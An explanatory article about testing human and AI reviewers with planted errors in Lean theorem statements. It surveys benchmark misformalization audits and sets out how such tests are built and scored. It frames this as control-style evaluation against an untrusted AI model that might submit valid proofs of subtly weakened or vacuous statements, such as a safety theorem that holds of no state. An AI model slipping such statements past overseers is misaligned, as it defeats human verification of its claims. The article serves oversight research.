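# Testing reviewers with planted errors in formal theorem statements and definitions

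## What does a machine-checked proof leave for a reviewer to check?

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks the proofs mechanically. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long or intricate for a referee to check, and engineers use them to prove that a program or chip meets its specification. Now that AI models write formal proofs too, proof assistants also offer a way to accept results from authors that people have little reason to trust.

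The software cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended, because the intention is not in the file. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means what its author or source intended. A *misformalization* is an unfaithful formal statement that the proof assistant accepts as well formed. An untrusted AI model could supply a flawless proof of a misformalization, and someone would have to catch the error by reading. Planted-error tests measure how often reviewers do this. Experimenters deliberately insert misformalizations, keep a record of them, and count how many the reviewers flag. The reviewers may be people, or AI models that the experimenters believe are not trying to deceive them. Such tests belong with control-style evaluations, which assume that an AI model may be trying to get past its overseers and measure how well their safeguards work against it.

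### What the kernel checks

Lean splits its work between two programs. The elaborator, which is large and extensible, translates what a person or a model has typed, including abbreviations and automated steps, into a minimal core language. The kernel, which is small, checks the translated proof step by step. In the core language a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement, much as a compiler rejects a program that stores a word in a variable declared as a number. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* likens the kernel to an auditor who can check whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. But balanced accounts can belong to the wrong company, and the kernel can likewise accept a proof of a statement other than the one intended.

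Lean's website advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness in mathematical proof". Read literally, this guarantee is about proofs. When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions in the file and any axioms the proof uses. Mathlib, Lean's large community library of formalized mathematics, uses three axioms: `propext`, which makes equivalent propositions equal; `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice; and `Quot.sound`, which governs the construction of quotients. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a given theorem depends on.

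The list of axioms a proof depends on is worth reading. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, derives the theorem in a few lines from a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a string operation and the compiled code for it. Lean's kernel worked correctly. The proof used compiled code to settle a question, and `#print axioms` showed the extra axiom that this shortcut adds.

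Names and comments don't affect the check. If somebody renamed `Safe` to `Purple` throughout a file, the kernel would still accept it. Human readers rely heavily on names, so they can be misled by a definition whose content doesn't match its name. A *formal statement* therefore has to include the claim and every definition it relies on, not just the line that begins with "theorem".

### A safety theorem about nothing

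Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, never brings a system into a forbidden state, such as one in which the agent has switched off its own logging. An AI model returns the Lean file below. Earlier lines correctly define `State` (the possible states), `init` (the system's starting state), `step` (where `step s t` holds if the policy can take the system from `s` to `t` in one move) and `Forbidden`.

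```lean
inductive Reachable : State → Prop where
  | next (s t : State) : Reachable s → step s t → Reachable t

theorem policy_safe : ∀ s : State, Reachable s → ¬ Forbidden s := by
  intro s h
  exfalso
  induction h with
  | next _ _ _ _ ih => exact ih
```

The first line introduces `Reachable` as a property of states. `inductive` means that a state has this property only if it follows from finitely many applications of the rules below. The only rule, `next`, makes `t` reachable if `s` is reachable and the policy can step from `s` to `t`. The `theorem` line is the claim that no reachable state is forbidden, where `∀` means "for all", the arrow means "implies" and `¬` means "not".

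The proof starts after `by`. `intro s h` picks an arbitrary state `s` and assumes, under the name `h`, that it is reachable. `exfalso` replaces the goal about forbidden states with a contradiction, which the proof must now derive from `h`. `induction h with` goes through the rules that could have made `s` reachable. The only such rule is `next`, which the last line handles. `next` needs an earlier reachable state, for which the induction already supplies a contradiction (`ih`), and `exact ih` uses that contradiction to finish the proof.

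Nothing is wrong with this proof. The rule `next` makes new reachable states only out of old ones, and no rule supplies the first, so no state is reachable at all, not even the initial one. The theorem is *vacuous*: it is true only because its condition can never be met. It would stay true of a policy whose very first move led to a forbidden state. The file lacks one line in the definition:

```lean
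  | start : Reachable init
```

With that line in place, Lean rejects the proof above, and a valid proof exists only if the policy avoids the forbidden states. A reader who knows the idiom will look for the starting rule out of habit. Other readers will see a sensible name, a correct rule, and the same theorem line a faithful file would have.

In a misformalization, the proof is valid but the statement is wrong. This differs from a kernel bug, which lets a proof assistant accept an invalid proof of a statement that may be correct. Independent checkers and quick patches protect against kernel bugs, but they would not make a proof assistant reject `policy_safe`, because its proof is valid.

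Kernel bugs did occur in 2026. A Lean release on 22 July fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the false proof to a missing check in the kernel. His team fixed the bug within an hour of the report. The false proof had also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, because of an unrelated bug in that version.

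### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The largest public exercise in checking an AI-assisted proof began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. Much of what mathematicians want to know about prime numbers depends on it. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines. He said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he concedes that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Confidence in the result could therefore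 hardly depend on anyone understanding the proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless certified "both the statement and the proof". The two communities wrote this joint statement, though press accounts tend to credit it to two bodies that endorsed it, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. The statement went through four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on his Xena project's blog eight days before the announcement. The criteria are that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that the code proves that very statement, and that the proof is valid and doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean.

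Machines did most of the checking of the proof itself. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, a plain record of the proof that contains no executable code and so cannot tamper with the checker. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged his own runs at MIT. All 175,187 modules compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted each of them. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, which rules out the compiler shortcut behind the Fermat "proof". The checker Nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the reason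 for using several kernels is that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another that different people wrote in a different programming language.

The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Sutherland's run of that kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November. This matters little because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that helped to find the proof. Someone who distrusts the model need not rely on that log alone, since the files are public and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the comparison.

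The work on the statement was different, and most of it had already been done. Mathlib already contained a one-line definition named `RiemannHypothesis`, which Sutherland reprints in his log. It is the claim that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number `s`, and `s` is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), which mathematicians have long understood, then the real part of `s` is one half. The exclusion of 1 looks odd to a newcomer, because the zeta function has no value at 1. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it a value there, and the definition excludes 1 so that this value doesn't affect the claim. A reader needs some knowledge of both the mathematics and the software to understand even this one line.

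Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote that line. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Proving known theorems about definitions tests them, because a badly wrong definition tends to make some expected theorem unprovable. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) had also adopted Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, with the proof left blank.

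Because an accepted version existed, nobody had to judge whether anything the AI had written was faithful. Members of the community made a small file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was identical to it. Software could do this check because it only had to compare the theorem with a *reference statement*, one that trusted people have written or approved, without interpreting what either meant. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether the proof would yield other propositions known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a second way to catch a faulty formulation.

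People still have to check Mathlib's own definition by reading it. The communities write that experts in Lean and in number theory had "carefully vetted" it, but they don't name the experts or describe how the vetting was done. Nobody planted errors in the library for the experts to find, so the episode doesn't show how often such vetting catches a wrong definition.

### The case for reading only the statement

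The Riemann proof is an extreme example of how formalization is supposed to help human reviewers. If the kernel is sound and the axioms are standard, the kernel will not accept a proof of a statement that does not follow from them, however long the proof is and whoever produced it. People can therefore leave the proof to the machine and give all their attention to the statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, describes trust as moving from the producer to the checker, and lists three things that the kernel does not cover: added axioms, shortcuts in the proof, and the faithfulness of the statement. Software can report the axioms and the shortcuts, but a person has to read the formal statement to judge whether it matches the conjecture in the title. This arrangement is attractive to anyone worried about deception by an AI model, because a dishonest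 author who could once have hidden a false step anywhere in 17 million lines can now mislead reviewers only through the statement.

A machine-checked proof reduces what a reviewer has to check, but by less than the contrast between 17 million lines and one line suggests. Sutherland's export of the proof holds 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). The export of the five headline statements, which include the hypothesis and its analogue for a wider family of functions, holds 51,692, about 3.5 per cent as many but still far more than anyone would read in an afternoon. Reviewers could skip nearly all of these because they came from Mathlib and other people had been using them for some time. The argument is strongest when the new text is short and everything it depends on has been in use for a long time.

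A reviewer who skips the proof can also miss a clue that something is wrong. In an ordinary mathematical paper, a referee who worked through the argument for `policy_safe` would see at once that it never mentions what the policy does, and would become suspicious. This clue is not dependable, because a determined author could bury it under pages of irrelevant lemmas.

The code that accompanies a result does not always contain the statement a reader expects, either. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem (quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never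 claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, though a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

### When the model supplies the definitions

In May 2025, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6*, on Lean's discussion forum, a full formalization of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis. It contained no `sorry`, the keyword that marks a gap in a Lean proof, but it used its own versions of the functions involved. Five minutes later, another user quoted a comment in the code that accurately labelled the zeta function a stub, a stand-in for the real definition. He could also compare the stub with the accepted zeta function in Mathlib. A reviewer has less help of this kind when an author introduces new definitions, because most of what made the error easy to find is missing.

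In newer areas, even experts may disagree about which statement counts. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its work included a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another of the famous prize problems, and later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the official description of the problem expressly excludes the weak kind of existence that the code establishes, unless it is accompanied by further properties. This is one critic's heated view, but it concerns what the theorem establishes, so the objection would still apply even if every line of the proof were valid.

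Definitions are harder still to check in formal theory about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If a model offers a theorem that a certain training method always yields a corrigible agent, one that does not resist correction, somebody has to define "corrigible", "agent" and "resist", and no library holds accepted versions. If the model writes the definitions along with the proof, a comparison program has no existing text to match them against, and there are no known theorems that a good definition ought to reproduce. The definition of `Reachable` was easy to repair because everybody agrees on what reachability is. For "corrigible", a reviewer has to compare the formal text with an idea that researchers are still working out, and could mistake a missing line for a reasonable choice.

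## What goes wrong in formal statements, and how often?

Misformalizations written to deceive are hard to find, but authors have published many by accident. Many of these are in benchmarks, the problem sets that developers use to score AI provers. A benchmark item usually pairs a problem in ordinary language with a Lean statement and leaves the proof blank. An auditor can compare the two versions, and several teams did so in 2025 and 2026. The errors they found were not planted, so the audits give no detection rates, but they show which mistakes a realistic test of reviewers should contain.

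### How many statements are wrong

*Ground False*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports an audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. The audit found 204 statements (56 per cent) unfaithful to their exercises. Of these, 104 are mathematically false, and the other 100 are not false but have a different meaning from the exercise. The auditors used Lean to check provability, an AI model to judge faithfulness, and people to review the results. They classified the errors by provability (whether a proof of the formal statement exists), logical strength (whether the statement claims more or less than the exercise) and root cause (the slip that produced the error).

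By the same procedure, between 4.8 and 60.0 per cent of the statements in each of six other benchmarks were unfaithful, so no single error rate applies to formal statements in general. The auditors attributed most of the difference between benchmarks to how the curators had worked.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked more problems in less depth. They wrote programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards, and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. For example, when a statement contains a division, one program tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that the divisor is not zero, and warns if it fails. Another program looks for counterexamples among small values. The scan produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a mechanical certificate that something is wrong.

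Both totals need some care. The 13 versions overlap, so one defect can count several times. Half of the certified issues, 199, are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. These are facts that the file assumes without proof, which is a defect, but a different one from a statement that means the wrong thing. In ProofNet, the scan certified only 5 issues, while *Ground False* reports 104 false statements. The two teams may have used slightly different versions, but a gap that size suggests automatic certification misses most of what a closer audit finds.

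The third audit covers miniF2F, a set of 488 problems drawn mostly from school competitions and olympiads. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the ordinary-language and Lean versions disagreed in more than half of the problems. Some disagreements were due to the ordinary-language version, which might ask a question without giving the answer that the Lean statement contained, but the team still corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had been unprovable, one of them because of a missing pair of parentheses, and 169 had been easier in Lean than in the original.

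### Which errors a proof can survive

The relation between a formal statement and the intended claim matters a good deal to someone reviewing a statement that comes with a proof. The formal statement is *weaker* if it follows easily from the intended claim but not the other way round, and *stronger* in the reverse case. ("Easily" is needed because, in strict logic, a true statement follows from anything.) It is *false* if someone can refute it. The labels overlap, since a statement that claims too much is often false. A vacuous statement, like `policy_safe`, is an extreme case of a weak one.

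A sound kernel already protects reviewers from the 104 false statements in ProofNet, because it would reject any proof an AI model submitted for them. A true statement that is stronger than intended does little harm, since the intended claim follows from it. The dangerous statements are those that are too weak, vacuous, or true but about something else, and these would be among the other 100.

In experiments, AI provers scored higher when statements were oversimplified. Ospanov and colleagues had labelled 81 miniF2F problems "excessively simplified". Goedel-V2, an open AI prover, proved 73 of them as originally published and 55 after the team restored the intended difficulty. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, dropped from 47 to 17. False statements lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified defects, on which two provers had scored zero, and repaired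 them by hand. One prover then solved three of them, and the other solved two.

### The slips behind them

**Missing and extra hypotheses.** In a problem from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, 997 points lie in a plane, the midpoint of every pair is marked with a red dot, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red dots. An early Lean version, in the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench, didn't require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red dot, so the statement was false. Omissions like this are common. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts audited a sample of AI-written lemmas that AI provers had failed to prove. The experts could not prove 22 per cent of them either, mostly because the model had left out a condition, such as a set being non-empty.

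Dropping an assumption makes a theorem stronger, but the stronger theorem may still be true. For example, an exercise in Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions, which the Lean version allows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use the exercise to illustrate a missing hypothesis and mistakenly write that the result needs the restriction to finite dimensions. Given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the map's null space is the subspace required in the exercise. A proof of the Lean statement would therefore settle the exercise.

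A condition missing from the conclusion has the opposite effect. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that any group of 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The Lean version allows *p* to be any number. This makes the statement much weaker than the exercise, and it can be proved trivially by choosing *p* = 1 and the subgroup with a single element.

An extra hypothesis also weakens a theorem, because a proof no longer has to settle the cases it excludes. In miniF2F, a problem about an equation with three fractions came with three added assumptions that the denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted them because they don't appear in the problem and the result holds without them. But writing a fraction already presupposes that its denominator isn't zero, so one could defend the original formal statement as more faithful. *Ground False*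 itself describes judgements of faithfulness as subjective, and figures such as "more than half" depend partly on how strict the auditors were.

**Wrong quantifier.** Another ProverBench problem is to prove that for any real number α there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers (*p*, *q*) for which *p*/*q* lies within 1/*q*² of α. A user on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's discussion forum, pointed out that the formal version only requires a suitable pair for each natural number *n*, and the pair can be the same every time. For α = 2.4, the fraction 2/1 works for every *n*. The formal claim is weaker than the intended one, and for positive α it is easy to prove. (The original problem is false for some negative α, such as −2, because it allows only positive fractions.) Swapping quantifiers can also make a claim stronger. In the definition of a limit, there is a suitable distance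 δ for every tolerance ε. If δ comes first, a single δ has to work for every ε, so the claim is usually false and therefore unprovable.

**Wrong type or domain.** What is the smallest whole number *n* for which 1/2 < *n*/9? The answer is 5, and one of the statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce puts it like this:

```lean
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5 := by sorry
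```

`IsLeast` means that 5 is the smallest member of the set in braces. The inequality matches the problem symbol for symbol. But the line doesn't specify ordinary fractions, so Lean treats every number as a natural number and drops the remainder when it divides. Then 1/2 equals 0, and *n*/9 is also 0 until *n* reaches 9. The smallest member of the set is therefore 9, not 5, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. Someone checking it against the textbook would miss the error unless they checked the numbers' type.

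**Library conventions.** In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a quantity on day *t* is *t*² − 12*t* + 180, and the problem is to find the day between 1 and 6 on which it equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In a Lean version that uses natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0 and the total is 180, so the claim that the quantity is 160 exactly when *t* = 2 is false. Mathlib similarly defines division by zero and the square root of a negative number to be 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that failing to rule out a zero divisor can instead make a goal trivial to prove.

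It isn't always clear which mistake caused an error. The same team classifies the 160 problem as a wrong domain and the 1/2 problem as a wrong definition, though both errors come from natural-number arithmetic. Reporting detection rates separately for each kind of error would require clearer boundaries between categories.

**Wrong definition.** Sometimes a library concept has the expected name but a different meaning. One miniF2F problem is to prove that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778, assuming that the cube root of *r* plus its reciprocal equals 3. In school mathematics the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's power function for real numbers, which is designed to fit a wider theory that includes complex numbers, gives (−8)^(1/3) the value 1. Under this definition some negative numbers satisfy the assumption but not the conclusion, and Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement has a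 counterexample. A wrong definition that is too easy to satisfy can also make a claim weaker while leaving it provable.

**Vacuous conditions.** An olympiad problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats with minimal period *N*. CombiBench formalized "minimal" as the condition that no number smaller than *N* is a period. Zero is smaller than *N*, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence meets the condition. As with the `Reachable` definition, the theorem applies to nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an AI-generated proof that uses this contradiction to prove the theorem without addressing the olympiad problem. The curators have since corrected the item.

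Wrongly including zero had a similar effect on a problem in FormalMATH, the largest of the five benchmarks. The problem assumes a sequence whose terms, summed over the divisors of *n*, equal 2ⁿ for every positive *n*. The Lean version also requires this for *n* = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can satisfy this assumption, so the theorem is vacuous. Including zero in the conclusion instead would have made the theorem stronger.

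### What surviving errors reveal about review

ProofNet appeared in 2023 and still contained false statements when the auditors looked, so publication and wide use clearly aren't enough to clean up a dataset. But some errors may have gone unnoticed because nobody read the statements, and the datasets don't record who checked each item or for how long. In November 2024, Jason Rute asked on Lean Zulip (2024) whether ProofNet's makers had deliberately translated it by machine, in which case he thought such errors were inevitable. If even regular users were unsure how the benchmark was translated, they could hardly have known how closely anyone had read each statement.

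Joseph Myers asked for the missing information in a Lean Zulip (2025) thread about FormalMATH. FormalMATH had described its checkers as 12 "International Mathematical Olympiad medalist-level human experts". Myers asked how much Lean experience they had, whether their instructions mentioned traps such as natural-number subtraction, how many people checked each statement, and how many of them found each error.

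With that last figure, we could roughly estimate the detection rate even without planted errors. Suppose two people check the same statements independently, each finds 20 errors, and 10 of the errors are the same. Each found half of the errors the other found, so each probably catches about half of all the errors. There would then be about 40 errors in total, and both checkers would have missed about 10 of them. This method overestimates the detection rate if some errors are harder to spot than others, because the two checkers will tend to miss the same ones.

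The best-documented review is described in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). A team that included mathematicians experienced in Lean spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from the journal. They reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper, and then had AI models search for errors. The models found mistakes in the team's formalization of 11 papers. For another seven, they found that the printed theorem is false without an additional assumption, usually a trivial one. Most of the 50 statements needed only definitions already in Mathlib, so trusted library definitions did not prevent mistakes in the lines that used them.

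Careful experts missed errors, but the share they missed is unknown because nobody reported how many they caught. Missing 11 errors would mean a detection rate of 90 per cent if the manual review had already removed 99, but only 50 per cent if it had removed 11. Both figures assume that the AI models found every error the reviewers missed. Nobody has reported another misformalization since the release, and by October 2026 AI provers had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are not false, but some could still be too weak.

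People often find a weak statement by trying to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 in a public list of Paul Erdős's problems. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial. Open problems are especially prone to this because they have no known proof to test the wording against. By October 2026, FormalConjectures, a collection made up largely of open problems, held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. One statement can need several fixes, so these figures don't give an error rate, but they show that people keep finding errors after publication.

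A good supply of realistic errors for testing reviewers already exists. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduces ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 AI-written formalizations with human labels. People judged 1,142 of them equivalent to the original exercise, which leaves 2,610 that are not. Some of those 2,610 will be false and so have no valid proof. A tester who wants to imitate an AI model that submits valid proofs would have to remove the false ones first.

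## How is a planted-error test of reviewers built and scored?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how often people notice errors an AI has planted in theorem statements; searches of the preprint literature in November 2026 found none. The closest studies each lack part of this design. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) planted errors in theorem statements for Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (another proof assistant), but fixed rules generated the errors and AI models reviewed the statements. In *LeanSide* (2026), human experts judged whether software had translated students' proof steps faithfully into Lean, but the errors were accidental. A direct test would have to combine methods from several studies.

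### Planting an error and confirming it

The experimenters begin with statements they believe to be faithful, and they need to check that they are. If one of these statements contains an unknown error, a reviewer who spots it will seem to have raised a false alarm. Expert review can miss such errors, as Browning and colleagues learned from their AI audits. *Fyan* (2026) reports that a recheck of 300 labeled statements changed 56 from "consistent" with the source text to "inconsistent", and none the other way. The recheck allowed only conversions that a reader would see at a glance, so some of the 56 changes may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by setting the criterion in advance and giving it to the reviewers.

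A vote among experts doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of the human judges accepted at least three formalizations that Lean shows to be unfaithful.

Next, the planter (whoever or whatever produces the errors) alters some of the statements, or a definition they rely on. If the test is meant to imitate an AI model that submits valid proofs, each altered statement must still have a proof. Existing test sets often don't meet this requirement. Of the 665 altered Lean statements in *claimcheck*, 293 are negations of the original theorem, which have no valid proof if the original is true. Only 29, in which "there exists" replaces "for all", are weaker by construction. That mix is reasonable for testing translations, which usually come without proofs, but a reviewer's success on the negations is weak evidence of how well they catch errors that a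 kernel lets through.

The experimenters then have to confirm that the alteration changed the meaning. For the errors that matter most, they can't do this by asking Lean to prove that the two versions are not equivalent, because an important theorem and a trivial weakening of it are logically equivalent if both are true. They have to compare the parts instead. In the exercise about groups of 312 elements, *p* = 1 satisfies the Lean version, which allows any number, but not the original, which requires a prime. This is enough to show that the requirements differ. For `policy_safe`, a policy whose first move leads to a forbidden state shows the difference, because the theorem is true of it only if the starting rule is missing.

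Searching only for a counterexample to the altered statement would confirm far fewer errors. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for both counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. The team ran it on 1,527 Lean statements that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, or that the team had made with known faults. It flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly according to the labels, but missed about 95 per cent of the unfaithful ones. Most of the statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. An alteration that looks as though it should make a theorem false may also leave it true. In another of the team's trials, an AI model tried to prove 50 theorems that had been altered by, for example, dropping a hypothesis or changing ≤ to <. It succeeded in 11 of 100 runs because the altered statement was still true.

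In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) take correct steps of mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, make altered versions that should be wrong, and ask an AI system to translate both into Lean. If the translations are faithful, the correct steps should be provable and the altered ones refutable. But the researchers point out that a system could pass both checks while discarding all the mathematics, by translating every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1. Proof and refutation can therefore show that a translation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

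Some alterations turn out to change only the wording. Software testers call these equivalent mutants and usually throw them away, but they are worth keeping as faithful statements in a test of reviewers.

### Controls, reviewers and judges

The test needs faithful statements as controls to distinguish a perceptive reviewer from one who objects to everything. The controls also have to look as if they might have been altered, or a reviewer could do well by looking for traces of editing. Amster and colleagues therefore rewrote more than half of their faithful items (1,029 of 1,854) without changing the meaning, for example by adding a double negation or swapping the two sides of an "if and only if". They used Lean to confirm each of the Lean rewrites. These changes would look suspicious to human reviewers, since people rarely write double negations in Lean. Reordering the hypotheses or choosing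 different variable names would look more natural.

An efficient design uses an altered and a faithful version of every statement and shows each reviewer only one of the two. Differences in difficulty between statements then affect the altered and faithful groups equally. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), an AI agent planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents, and every document went through all four kinds of review being compared. People remember statements they have already read, so a test of human reviewers needs different people to read the same version under different conditions.

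The same study included a way to check whether the test gave away its answers. In each document, three of the nine defects contradicted requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation. Reviewers who had not seen that conversation should have missed most of these defects. If they had caught many, the experimenters would have known that something else was revealing the answers.

A computer should decide at random which version each reviewer sees, in what order, and with which tools. It cannot assign expertise, so if regular Lean users do better than other mathematicians, this may be because they know Lean or because people who take up Lean are more careful to begin with.

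Reviewers' time should be limited, or at least recorded. If reviewers with a highlighting tool catch more errors but spend twice as long on each statement, reviewers without it might have done as well given the same time. A bonus for each error found encourages people to flag everything, while a flat fee per statement encourages them to hurry. Paying a fixed fee for a fixed session, with a bonus for correct decisions about both altered and faithful statements, avoids both incentives. All reviewers should get the same information about how common errors are, because people who expect many errors will flag more statements.

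Each flag should come with a short explanation and a mark at the place where the reviewer sees the problem, because a reviewer can flag an altered statement for a bad reason. Two experts then judge separately whether the explanation names the planted error, without knowing who wrote it or which tools that person used. They should also read the explanations attached to flags on controls, because a control can contain a real error. Two statements in Che and colleagues' data were labeled "faithful" although both are false when *n* = 0. If a reviewer finds such an error, the experimenters should correct the label for everyone who saw the statement. They should write down the rule for such corrections before they see any results, or they could correct only the labels that spoil their conclusion.

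### Scoring the flags

The *detection rate* is the share of planted errors that a reviewer flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of faithful statements that the reviewer flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a reviewer who flags every statement has a detection rate of 100 per cent.

The sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime") combines the two. It comes from a simple model of how people make uncertain decisions. Each statement arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer flags it if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Suspicion varies from statement to statement along a bell curve, and the curve for altered statements is centred higher than the curve for faithful ones. The index is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations:

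*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. A reviewer with 80 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms has a *d′* of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. If the false alarm rate is 60 per cent, for which *z* is 0.25, *d′* falls to about 0.59, even though detection is still 80 per cent. A reviewer who cannot tell altered statements from faithful ones at all has a *d′* of 0.

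| Detection rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | Average accuracy | Correct flags if 1 statement in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 60% | 7% |

The last column applies these rates to 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong. Each reviewer would flag 40 of the wrong ones. The first would also flag 190 faithful statements and the second 570, all of which someone would have to investigate.

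Average accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of faithful statements that the reviewer accepts. Amster and colleagues use it as their main score and call it macro recall. It is easier to explain than *d′*, but it changes when a reviewer merely becomes more suspicious. If the first reviewer lowered the threshold until the detection rate reached 95 per cent, the false alarm rate under the model would be about 48 per cent. *d′* would still be 1.68, but average accuracy would fall from 80 to about 73 per cent. A change in pay or instructions can easily shift the threshold, so a study of tools should report *d′* and the two rates used to calculate it.

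The index is reliable only if both bell curves have the same width. It is also infinite when a reviewer catches every error or never raises a false alarm, which often happens when there are few statements. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total number of statements. A perfect reviewer of 20 altered and 20 faithful statements then gets a *d′* of about 3.96.

Localization, meaning whether a reviewer names the planted error, should be scored separately from detection. If a reviewer flags 16 of 20 altered statements, but the expert judges find that only 10 of the explanations name the planted error, the detection rate is 80 per cent and the localization rate is 50 per cent. The difference is likely to be large when false alarms are common, since a reviewer who flags 60 per cent of faithful statements would probably flag about 12 of the 20 altered ones without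 noticing any error. The localization rate better indicates whether a reviewer can get an error fixed, but it shouldn't replace the detection rate in the formula for *d′*. The formula compares how often a reviewer flags altered and faithful statements, and faithful statements contain no planted error to name.

### How many reviews are enough?

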